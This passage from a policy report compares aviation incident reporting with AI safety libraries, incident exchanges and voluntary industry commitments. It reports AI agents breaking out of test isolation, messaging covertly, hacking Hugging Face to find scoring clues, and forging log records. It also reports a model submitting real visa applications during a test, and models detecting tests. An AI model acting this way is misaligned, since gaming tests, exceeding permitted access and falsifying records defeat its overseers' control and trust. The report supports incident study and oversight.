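The best arrangement is probably a mix of funding sources, with the most reliable income set aside for routine work. Dues or a levy would cover the permanent staff, with a public grant as a second source, and philanthropists could pay for new entries and independent tests. The library would keep at least a year's costs in reserve so that work could continue if one lab left. Selling support, as OpenSSL does, might bring in extra money. A small developer could pay for help installing a filter, but the instructions and warnings should stay free, since the developers least able to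 pay may have the weakest safeguards.

Funders should not get a vote on the library's entries in return for their money. The Core Infrastructure Initiative gave its contributors seats on the committee that chose which projects to support. This is tolerable when the committee is choosing whether to fund OpenSSL or another project. It would be much worse if a lab could pay for a vote on whether the library listed a rival's filter as broken.

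### Who may add, correct and withdraw an entry

Anyone can propose a change to OpenSSL's code, but since 2017 each change has needed approval from two authorized developers, one of them from the management committee. A safety library could use almost the same process, letting any lab, university or independent researcher submit a technique. Two reviewers would have to approve it, at least one of them with no financial tie to a frontier developer, and they would publish their reasons.

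Corrections should be easier to make than additions. The Frontier Model Forum has made a modest start with its scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* labels the scale Version 1.0 and invites public comments until 21 December 2026, after which the Forum will decide on changes in consultation with its members. Outsiders can therefore point out mistakes but cannot require an answer. A library could set a deadline, say 14 days, after which an unanswered report of failure would automatically appear on the entry as a dispute.

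CVE's managers can similarly mark a record as disputed while the parties argue, and a record they reject keeps its number, so anyone who follows an old reference learns what happened to it. The library should likewise keep a public record of when and why a safety technique was withdrawn, unless the details would help attackers. In that case, the public notice could be limited to the fact that the method has failed, while affected developers learn how through a confidential incident exchange.

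If a filter starts letting through weapon recipes, any one reviewer should be able to suspend its entry in the library that day. Permanent removal can wait for a panel that applies the lessons of the Hydrolevel case by excluding competitors and granting a right of appeal.

Some entries will become outdated without anyone reporting it, so each also needs an expiry date. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no such dates for its versions, but it now announces when support for each will end. A library entry might lapse after a year, or whenever a lab wants to use it on a new generation of models, unless somebody repeats the tests. The right interval is still a guess. Even a year may be too long for jailbreak filters, since a universal jailbreak defeated Anthropic's first classifiers within weeks.

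An outdated method can be worse than none. OpenSSL long supported SSLv2, an obsolete encryption protocol, for the sake of old systems. The DROWN attack could use that support to break into connections that used newer encryption. Walden counts the removal of such code among the improvements after Heartbleed.

Outdated advice can do harm too. For years many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months, and people responded with weak, predictable variations. The US standards agency NIST advised against the practice in 2017, but many offices kept it because it was in their rulebook. An AI developer could make a more serious mistake by trusting an old entry that lists a safeguard as effective. It might release a model with more dangerous abilities, or switch off a second safeguard to save money.

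Taking down an entry is also risky because a developer might remove a flawed filter and put nothing in its place. A withdrawal notice should therefore include instructions for what to do next. If the filter still stops most attacks, the right instruction may be to keep it running, add another and stop relying on it alone.

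## Turning incidents into shared fixes

A library can withdraw a broken safeguard only if somebody reports that it failed. The company that discovers the failure has reasons to keep quiet, and its rivals may keep using the same safeguard until they have their own accident. U.S. airlines had this problem in 1974.

That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and barely missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to AVweb's *ASRS*. Six weeks later a TWA crew misunderstood the same kind of instruction and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

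The United flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than crashes, and the people involved survive to explain what happened. The United States has collected reports of them from pilots since 1976, and AI companies are now trying to copy parts of that system.

### From a pilot's report to a cockpit rule

A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway, notices and climbs away can report the mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funds the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

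The FAA has promised not to use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension under certain conditions. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) lists them. The pilot must have reported within 10 days, the mistake must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it.

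Two aviation experts screen each report within three days. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can remove it, such as an airport with a confusing sign. NASA had sent more than 6,800 alerts and notices by 2021. Staff then match reports of the same event from different people, classify the causes and remove identifying details. They return the strip with the pilot's name to her as proof of filing and keep no record of her identity. They also change her airport to "ZZZ" in the report, which is an in-joke among pilots, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*. Anyone can search the anonymous reports in a public database.

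The system received its millionth report in 2012. Linda Connell, its director at the time, told the business aviation association NBAA (2012) that the system had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. She named the "sterile cockpit" rule as one of its bigger achievements.

In September 1974 the pilots of an Eastern Air Lines flight chatted about politics and used cars while descending towards Charlotte, North Carolina. They lost track of their altitude and crashed, killing 72 people. Reports to NASA helped show that distraction was a problem beyond one crew. In 1981 the FAA adopted the "sterile cockpit" rule, which prohibits non-essential conversation and tasks while an airliner is taxiing, taking off, landing or flying below 10,000 feet, except in cruise. Airlines put the rule in their manuals and trained crews to follow it. Some crews still broke it, including the pilots of a plane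 that crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people.

NASA could not have imposed the rule itself. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not demand or monitor corrective action, because taking sides could make people less willing to report. But this means a known danger can go unaddressed. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 85 times since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other there.

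### Choosing fixes and measuring the results

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is supposed to act on such records. It brings together regulators, manufacturers, airlines, unions and research groups, according to Wikipedia's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*. Besides accident reports, its members can use a pool of anonymous flight-recorder data and staff reports from many airlines. MITRE, which also operates the CVE list, runs the pool for the FAA.

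The Commercial Aviation Safety Team ranks types of accident by the share of people on board who die, so a crash that kills half of them counts as half a "full planeload". The 65 accidents in its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) add up to 13.9 planeloads. The ranking puts rare crashes that hardly anyone survives above more common accidents that wreck an aircraft but leave almost everyone alive.

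Specialists then propose fixes and estimate how much risk each would remove and how practical it would be. Members carry out the ones they agree on, and the team tracks how many airlines have done so and whether the danger declines. One early choice was equipment that compares an aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew about high ground, meant to prevent the kind of crash that killed the TWA passengers. Airlines adopted it partly because the FAA made it compulsory in 2000 and gave them until 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft.

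The team started in 1997 with the goal of cutting the fatality risk of US commercial flights by 80 percent within ten years. According to *CAST Safety Enhancements*, it reported an 83 percent cut. NHTSA (2016) dates the same reduction to between 1998 and 2008 and credits it to the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The team's contribution to this improvement is hard to estimate because flying was already getting safer. Werfelman (2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved about every ten years for five decades. ScienceBlog's *Airline safety continues to improve, new MIT study shows* gives the worldwide figures: one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

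If American flights had followed that trend, their risk would have fallen by about 50 percent in the team's first decade. It fell by 83 percent, to about a third of the level the trend predicts. The team may deserve credit for much of that difference. But the comparison is between American flights and flights worldwide, and fatal crashes in the United States are so rare that one more or fewer can change the result considerably. The team's record is good evidence that rivals can work together on safety, but weaker evidence of how many lives their cooperation saved.

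### What the voluntary system rests on

Compulsory rules provide much of the support for these voluntary programmes. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for commercial use in the United States until the FAA has certified its design, and an airline needs a certificate to operate. The FAA can therefore require changes based on lessons from incidents as a condition for flying.

Airlines must also report accidents, and an independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates them. The board can demand records, and it publishes what it thinks caused the accident. Manufacturers help with the technical work but do not write the conclusions. The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, but the government must respond to them.

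Accidents are also hard to hide, so outsiders can count them. Their totals depend on how they define an accident. For 2024, Flight Safety Foundation counted 132 accidents worldwide, while the airlines' trade association counted 46. Each group can still track whether safety is improving by using the same definition every year.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when certification is weak. US law lets the FAA delegate part of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power to move the tail, but important FAA officials did not know about the change. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little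 about the software to assess Boeing's work independently.

On 28 October 2018 the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. The captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention how they had regained control. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and could not stop it from diving. It crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

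The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work.

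Aviation had reporting systems throughout this period, but they did not make up for the regulator leaving too much of the checking to the manufacturer. AI developers do nearly all of the equivalent checking themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI's longest-running counterpart to these exchanges is an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. They may share three kinds of information, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

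- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks and tampering with training data.
- **Threats** include details about people trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- **Capabilities of concern** include a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

The companies may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, if Google learns of a jailbreak from Anthropic, it may use the jailbreak to test and improve its own filters, but it may not use information about a rival's dangerous capability to build a better product. The agreement is voluntary, so a member that does not report an incident does not break it.

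The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published a year later, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum calls the results promising but does not give the number of reports or an example of a safeguard that a member repaired, so it is hard to tell whether the exchange works as well as the Forum says.

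According to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, OpenAI has confirmed that members use the exchange to share information about outsiders who make cheap copies of American models through distillation. The companies have an obvious reason to cooperate on this, since it protects their income as well as their safeguards, but they have less reason to tell rivals about their own accidents.

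The Forum thinks voluntary exchanges suit near misses, while legal duties to report should cover clearly defined serious incidents. It argues that if the duties are too broad, authorities will get too many trivial reports and companies will share less with one another. Aviation divides reports in much the same way. But NASA does not compete with the airlines or take their money, and it publishes the anonymous reports. The Forum's members fund and oversee their own exchange, and the public cannot see what they share.

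The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership and to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish. These tools could go in the restricted tier of a shared library.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A broader exchange is still only a proposal. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an Nvidia manager said SAFE was modeled on NASA's reporting system. He compared the software that runs an AI agent, which can record everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

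Members would have to report when an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report some near misses. They would preserve the agent's instructions, actions and access rights as evidence.

| Time limit | What a member would do |
|---|---|
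| As soon as possible | Warn the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where security and legal limits allow |
| 90 days | Report progress on repairs |

A member would have to report an incident even if it arose from a mistake about whether a test was real. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the episode in October.

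SAFE's staff would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend fixes. They might also publish tests, detection rules and sample settings that other organisations could reuse. SAFE could therefore supply a library with new entries and evidence that old ones had failed.

The draft lacks the legal protection that made pilots willing to report, because SAFE could not promise a company that a regulator would waive a penalty. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so someone could use the evidence a company preserves for SAFE to sue the company. NASA's system also excludes accidents, while SAFE would handle actual break-ins, where the legal danger is greatest.

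An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This claim is plausible for security firms, which have exchanged warnings about hackers for years. It is less reassuring about frontier developers, whose own models would be the subject of many reports. Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Google was also absent when it launched.

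Both SAFE and the Forum's agreement also rely mainly on companies to report incidents, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline. An engineer who notices an agent misbehaving would first have to persuade her employer to report it. A confidential reporting form for individual staff, with protection against dismissal, would be closer to the aviation model.

SAFE has not begun to operate. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a request for comments.

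### What the Hugging Face break-in could teach other labs

The incident that preceded the SAFE proposal is a good case for judging how much one lab can learn from another's accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

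Another lab could draw at least four practical lessons from METR's account.

- **Check shared services.** The agents ran in separate environments but installed software through the same service, and they used it to leave messages. A lab that tests each environment on its own would miss this.
- **Remove impossible tasks.** Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be attacked in the required way. Agents with such tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. A lab could check the tasks beforehand, or give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.
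- **Protect the logs.** About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained some false records that agents had created, all apparently small experiments. A monitor needs a record that the agents cannot change.
- **Test groups of agents.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Tests of a single agent would not reveal this.

These lessons describe the danger well but are not a finished library entry, because nobody has measured whether the remedies work. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyberattack filters during the test. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. A rival reading the report still has to work out which safeguard to install and test it for itself.

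There had also been earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a model first gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June. A near-miss system should catch events like these, whether or not staff noticed them at the time. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that, after the break-in, other developers found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. An earlier report from any of them might have helped in the way that United's warning could have helped TWA.

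### Who had to agree to the investigation

METR could investigate only because OpenAI let it in. Two METR employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. The table compares the terms they worked under with what a permanent investigator could do with powers like the NTSB's.

| Matter | METR at OpenAI | Permanent investigator |
|---|---|---|
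| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July, which left out a later intrusion into its own systems | Could follow the evidence before and after the break-in |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them at OpenAI's request | Could also examine training, safeguards and planned repairs |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI supplied | Could demand other records and order the company to preserve the model |
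| Publication | OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public | Could publish its own conclusions and withhold secrets under fixed rules |

OpenAI was more cooperative than these terms required. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice after METR pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

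Even so, METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and cuts, though it stands by its conclusions. A permanent investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

Such an investigator could also look for causes. METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would work. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator with access to several companies could also compare their incidents, which would help distinguish a fault at OpenAI from a weakness in how the whole industry trains agents.

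More time would also have helped METR examine the evidence. Many transcripts were so long that the team had to rely on AI agents to read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. A permanent body could prepare and test its own tools before the next incident.

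No authority required an independent investigation of the break-in. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials considered it below their threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation either.

Companies and governments have since concentrated on disclosure. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains six reports and a voluntary policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models. In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents the same month, according to Hoefer. The government would learn of more accidents if disclosure were faster, but somebody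 would still have to find the causes and share the fixes.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a fix that takes three years to develop can still protect passengers for a long time. But a frontier model may be out of date within months, so an investigation as slow as those that follow many air crashes could end up precisely explaining a model that nobody uses any more. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and closed it to researchers, so METR could not reproduce any of its behaviour.

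Lessons about the system around a model should last longer than lessons about the model itself. A service that lets supposedly isolated agents exchange messages is dangerous whichever model the lab runs. An incident exchange could therefore start with faults in logs, access rights and test environments, because those fixes are the most likely to carry over.

AI also has few events that can be compared with one another. Aviation experts have sorted reports into the same categories for decades, and they know how many flights take off, so they can calculate a rate. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident, or as 700 if each agent counts separately. It is also unclear whether to divide by the number of agents, the hours they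 run or the tasks they attempt. Until companies agree on what to count and what to divide by, a rise in reports could mean that models are getting worse or that people are looking harder for incidents.

Secrecy is a harder difference to overcome. Pilots at competing airlines fly similar aircraft, and they give away no commercial advantage by describing a confusing runway sign. A useful AI report, however, may reveal how a company trains its models. OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training and limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

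The public may never learn of an AI incident. People found out about the recent ones through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government testers, GovAI notes. With models that anyone can download, there may be no developer watching. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, according to Matias and Zhang. If someone released a worm like that, the first report would probably have to come from a victim.

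## Voluntary AI standards since 2016 and how well companies kept them

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which incidents to disclose, and much of their other safety work is also voluntary. Since 2016, they have made several rounds of public promises about this work. Each round filled a gap left by the previous one, but none gave outsiders the power to enforce the promises.

### Principles, frameworks and certificates

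In September 2016 Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies discuss the effects of AI with researchers and civil society. Its members endorsed general tenets, such as making AI systems secure and understandable. Companies also wrote their own principles, such as Google's 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons. These statements were mostly too general for an engineer to work out from them which tests to run before releasing a chatbot.

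The US standards agency NIST addressed that gap in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It would *map* how patients might use the chatbot and who could get hurt, *measure* how often it gives dangerous advice, and *manage* the risk, for example by sending questions about overdoses to a nurse. *Govern* covers the rules and responsibilities that ensure somebody does the other three. NIST sets no pass mark, so the hospital decides how many dangerous answers are too many. NIST also does not inspect anyone or issue certificates.

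Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023. To qualify, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and justify leaving out any of the listed controls. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certifier then examines the records and interviews staff. Certificates normally last three years, with a check every year.

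The certificate proves that a company runs this management system in the part of its business that the certifier examined, but not that any model is safe. A developer with a weak filter could pass if it had assessed the risk, recorded why it accepted the risk and reviewed the decision on schedule. Anthropic obtained the certificate in January 2025, but a customer would learn more about its filters from its classifier test results.

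### The White House commitments of 2023

NIST and the ISO committee wrote for any organisation that builds or uses AI, so they wrote little about dangers specific to the most powerful models. The Biden administration turned to the companies that train those models, and in July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. These included promises to test their own models by attacking them before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws.

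Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

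The first version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then available. Read literally, it did not apply to a new model that merely matched OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version included a way to check on progress. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything about what it had done.

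### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The White House commitments required companies to test for dangers but did not specify which results should stop a release. Sixteen companies addressed that question at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included all seven original White House signers and, for the first time, firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. This is the strictest promise in any of the joint pledges, but companies can easily weaken it because each sets its own thresholds and nobody else has to approve them.

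### The White House accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 most leading developers had published frameworks, but models were still escaping their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. The next pledge therefore focused on who checks that a company's controls work.

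On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The accord followed a voluntary framework from August that lets the government review frontier models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

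Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
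3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls again.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The fourth layer could matter most. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly could have overruled the executives. Whether it would have depends on its members, and the one-page accord leaves most such details to the companies.

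The accord has no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", but House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more exactly as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The voluntary approach was deliberate, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

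The immediate burden on the signers was probably small. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that all six companies already followed several of the practices.

The part useful to a shared library is a promise to meet regularly and establish "standards and best practices" for AI safety. These meetings could decide what evidence an entry needs, or which safeguards every developer should run. No such standard appears to have been published by early December. The government's main follow-up has been its October demand for immediate disclosure of incidents. Three of the signers are reportedly planning their own standards body.

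The signers acknowledged that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. They disagree with some people close to the president about how much remains to be done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

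### The Paris Call of November 2026

The accord bound companies from one country and covered only their internal organisation. On 9 November, a meeting hosted by President Macron of France produced a wider declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments and ten companies signed that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the text remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

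Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the declaration and the accord.

The Paris signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create "a publicly accessible shared repository". This comes closest to renewing the Frontier Model Forum's 2023 promise of a public library. The declaration lists red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results as possible contents. These would again help a developer find a weak filter but not replace it. The declaration does not specify who would run or pay for the repository, or when it would open.

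Developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but did not agree on when to use those mechanisms. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now allows very little outside testing could argue that it already complies.

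The signers also committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could become a serious obligation, but it has little effect where no authority has adopted a standard for frontier models. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits the word. Neither version explains who would verify what. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

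### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The voluntary commitments to the White House are the oldest of these pledges with frontier developers and the one that researchers have measured most thoroughly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signers. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For each indicator, a company got one point if there was sufficient evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

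The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and most of their points came automatically |
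| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the list |
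| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Nobody got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study has two averages for the security of model weights because it lists the data company Palantir's score as zero in one place and full marks in another. Security of model weights was the weakest area by either average. This is worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters.

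The information-sharing score is the most relevant to a shared library. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information about risks, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum. As the contribution game would predict, contributing to a group was less common than simply joining one.

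The Forum's six members took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes advice on how to carry out safety commitments. But the members were also the richest developers and had the most models to document. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers' practices already fit the commitments better.

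### What public evidence can and cannot show

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees but keep it private so that those employees don't learn how it works. Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security can weaken it, but they note that at least one company publicly satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

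The method can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The scoring was not straightforward either. Two researchers judged every item separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores before the team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, it was unclear how much "advancing privacy" would be enough.

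Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour. It is strong evidence that the public could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised, but much weaker evidence that the companies broke their promises. In an earlier check with similar results, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers about their progress after a year, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information.

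### The frameworks published after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because the companies agreed to publish their frameworks. Four more companies joined the original 16 signers. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had found 12 published frameworks, ten of them from the original signers. The other six original signers (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu) were not on METR's list.

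Six of the 12 published frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, include all nine elements that METR looks for. Cohere's includes four and has no capability thresholds, although thresholds were central to what the companies had promised in Seoul. By METR's count, Naver's and Nvidia's also lack them.

The commitments also differ in how firmly they are worded. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". xAI described the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could keep to that text without ever using them.

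METR compares documents, so its count cannot show whether companies follow them. Broader scorecards are meant to assess conduct too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D on plans for keeping AI under human control if it matches or surpasses people. The institute has an interest in the result, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement.

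FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of safeguards is newer and relies less on opinion. It also shows that a published framework guarantees little, since xAI and Google had both published one and their models were still cheap to break.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that disclosure alone can solve the problem. He compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices, and rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest in design, though he considers them the arrangement that actually governs the most capable systems. He also notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. A company could then keep its promise to test a model and publish the results, and still mislead everyone, including itself. Rost made the ratings alone and presents his conclusions as hypotheses, but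 the concern about models detecting tests does not depend on his ratings.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

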